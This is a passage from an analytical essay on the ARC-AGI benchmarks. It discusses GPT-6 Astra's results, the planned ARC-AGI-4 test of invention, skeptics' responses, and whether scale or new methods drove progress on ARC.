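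Astra's results on broader measures were mixed. Pixel Magazine reports that Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, ranked it clearly first. Artificial Analysis, which tests knowledge, code and reading, gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on banking support and on reasoning over long documents. A skeptic can argue that a real breakthrough in general intelligence should have raised scores everywhere. Another possible explanation, based on Chollet's distinction between fluid and crystallized ability, is that a model can get much better at learning unfamiliar games without knowing more law or banking.

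### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

Case and Danger say the subject of the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is open-ended innovation, which the 2019 definition hardly discusses. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate both this and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better AI. The designers of the earlier tests knew the right answers, or at least what counted as winning a game, but a test of invention would require a system to produce something nobody had thought of.

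Such a test would be hard to fit into Chollet's formula, which measures difficulty by the shortest program that reaches the required skill. If nobody knows what a good solution looks like, there is no such program to measure. The designers could solve this by writing a checker, such as a simulator that measures how far an invented machine throws a ball. But the task would then provide checkable feedback, one of the two conditions under which the foundation says current systems already do well. If human judges scored the inventions instead, the results would depend on their taste.

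Another difficulty is that ARC has always used tasks that ordinary people find easy, but few people produce paradigm-shifting ideas. Most people invent things only in small ways, such as making up a new rule for a children's game or finding a use for a broken umbrella. A test that only exceptional people could pass would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary human intelligence.

AI systems were already producing new results in mathematics when the foundation was planning this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model had helped solve long-standing mathematical problems before its release. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra was the only model to solve any of 68 open problems in a benchmark based on Paul Erdős's questions. It solved two, at up to $300 per attempt, and a computer checked the proofs. Extra runs that did not count toward the official score cost more than $220,000.

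The January remark about science fiction joined two ideas, efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 showed a kind of efficient adaptation, and proving an open conjecture is a kind of innovation. Neither result combines the two, but eight months after the remark, each seemed much less remote.

### What other skeptics made of the results

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules that a system can manipulate, as well as the patterns in a neural network. Astra's compact notes on the games looked to him like exactly this kind of model. He called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product worked this way.

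Whether the result vindicates Marcus depends on how the notes came about. OpenAI credits Astra to large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it has described no hand-built symbolic component. If the model learned to write such notes during training, the result supports both Marcus's view that symbolic models are valuable and his opponents' view that a neural network could learn to use symbols without anyone building them in. Marcus said it was disappointing that outsiders knew so little about how the system worked.

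Marcus did not accept the score as proof of AGI. He called the robustness of Astra's symbolic modeling "THE key question", and he suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where answers can be checked. The foundation had said something similar in January. He also named his own test, ten tasks on which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

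Case and Danger's puzzle solver has no neural network, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They favor combining neural and symbolic approaches, as Chollet did in 2020. Faisal, reporting on the 2026 contest, credits its gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

Melanie Mitchell's doubts are about how models reach their answers. If her group's findings about unintended rules also hold for models released since the summer of 2026, a high score can still overstate a model's ability to abstract, whether the score came from scale or from a new method.

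### The case for scale

Supporters of scaling can answer that the models that beat ARC did so with much more computation. Reinforcement learning takes computation during training, and long chains of reasoning take it during use. o3-preview scored higher when OpenAI gave it more computation per puzzle. One user in intenex's thread responded to the claim that each version of ARC needs new ideas by writing, "Nah - ten times the params, ten times the test time compute."

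Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made an earlier version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in 2019, the same year as Chollet's paper. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that use growing computation then overtake those systems, as had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A system that tries many chains of reasoning and is trained on the successful ones uses both.

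ARC followed much the same course. Until 2023 the best contest entries relied mainly on hand-written grid operations. Systems built on language models overtook them in 2024, and by 2026 Tufa Labs was finding that its model played worse with hand-made tools. Pretraining also appears to have been necessary for this success. The foundation itself holds that reasoning depends on knowledge, which implies that a model needs broad knowledge before it can reason well, and models get most of that knowledge from pretraining.

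In June 2024, some supporters of scaling, friends of Patel, predicted that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning would supply what was missing. Chollet called that the hard part. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. The speed of progress since then supports the friends' view, though outsiders can't tell how much the companies had to invent to achieve it.

Sutton's essay, however, recommends methods that improve with computation. It does not claim that any method will work with enough computation, so it does not settle the matter in favor of scale. Static inference improved very slowly on ARC, so a reader of Sutton could have looked for a different method in 2023. Chollet's proposal to guide a program search with a trained network itself combined search and learning. He and Sutton also object to systems that succeed because of knowledge put in by hand. They differ over experience.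 Sutton welcomes as much learning as computation allows, while Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for every extra bit of training data it needs.

### Three claims about scaling

Much of the argument comes from using "scaling" for three different claims, and the evidence on each is different.

Between 2020 and 2024, ARC tested the claim that **larger pretraining alone is enough**, and the evidence is against it. Training computation grew more than a hundredfold, yet the best static model scored 14% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Every high score since has come from a system that reasoned at length, searched or retrained itself. Some uncertainty remains, because trouble with reading grids lowered the early scores, and nobody has published results for a 2026 pretrained model without any later training. Astra scored 96.7% on the games with its reasoning effort set to "none", but this doesn't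 fill the gap, because OpenAI had still trained it with reinforcement learning and the adapter let it build up a record over hundreds of moves. Few supporters of scaling now defend the claim, and OpenAI lists pretraining as only one of the factors behind Astra.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that **more computation of every kind is enough**. More computation has improved almost every method tried on ARC. But extra spending on each answer can't explain most of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, because the cost per puzzle stayed roughly level. AI companies may have used the extra computation for training instead, but they seldom publish how much they use.

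**New methods were needed.** The offline contest supports this. Its entries ran on four graphics cards in both 2025 and 2026, yet the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91%. The open models behind the 2026 entries may have taken more computation to train, but the contest teams' own methods also made a large difference. The claim holds only if "new methods" includes better training data, better reinforcement learning and many small improvements, as well as the kind of single new idea Chollet had hoped for. The result also doesn't show that the methods he favored were necessary. The top systems were still large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning is decades old. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. It was right if training models to keep precise notes and plan over long periods counts as a new idea, but many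 researchers would call that a refinement of what they were already doing.

Supporters of scaling sometimes include such improvements in a single quantity, effective computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after two years with 1/36 of the computation.

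This summary is fair if the old method could have produced the same result with more computation, but misleading if the old method would have leveled off. On ARC, static inference looked as though it would have leveled off.

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and large experiments need a lot of computation. A company with more computing power can test more ideas, even if the model it finally releases takes fairly little computation to train. So computation may have driven much of the progress on ARC indirectly, by helping researchers discover the methods that worked.

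If Chollet and colleagues' estimate is right, Greenblatt's older method, program search with GPT-4o, could also have passed the original target in 2024 for millions of dollars. In that case, better methods were needed to make the result affordable, at least on the first and easiest version of the test.
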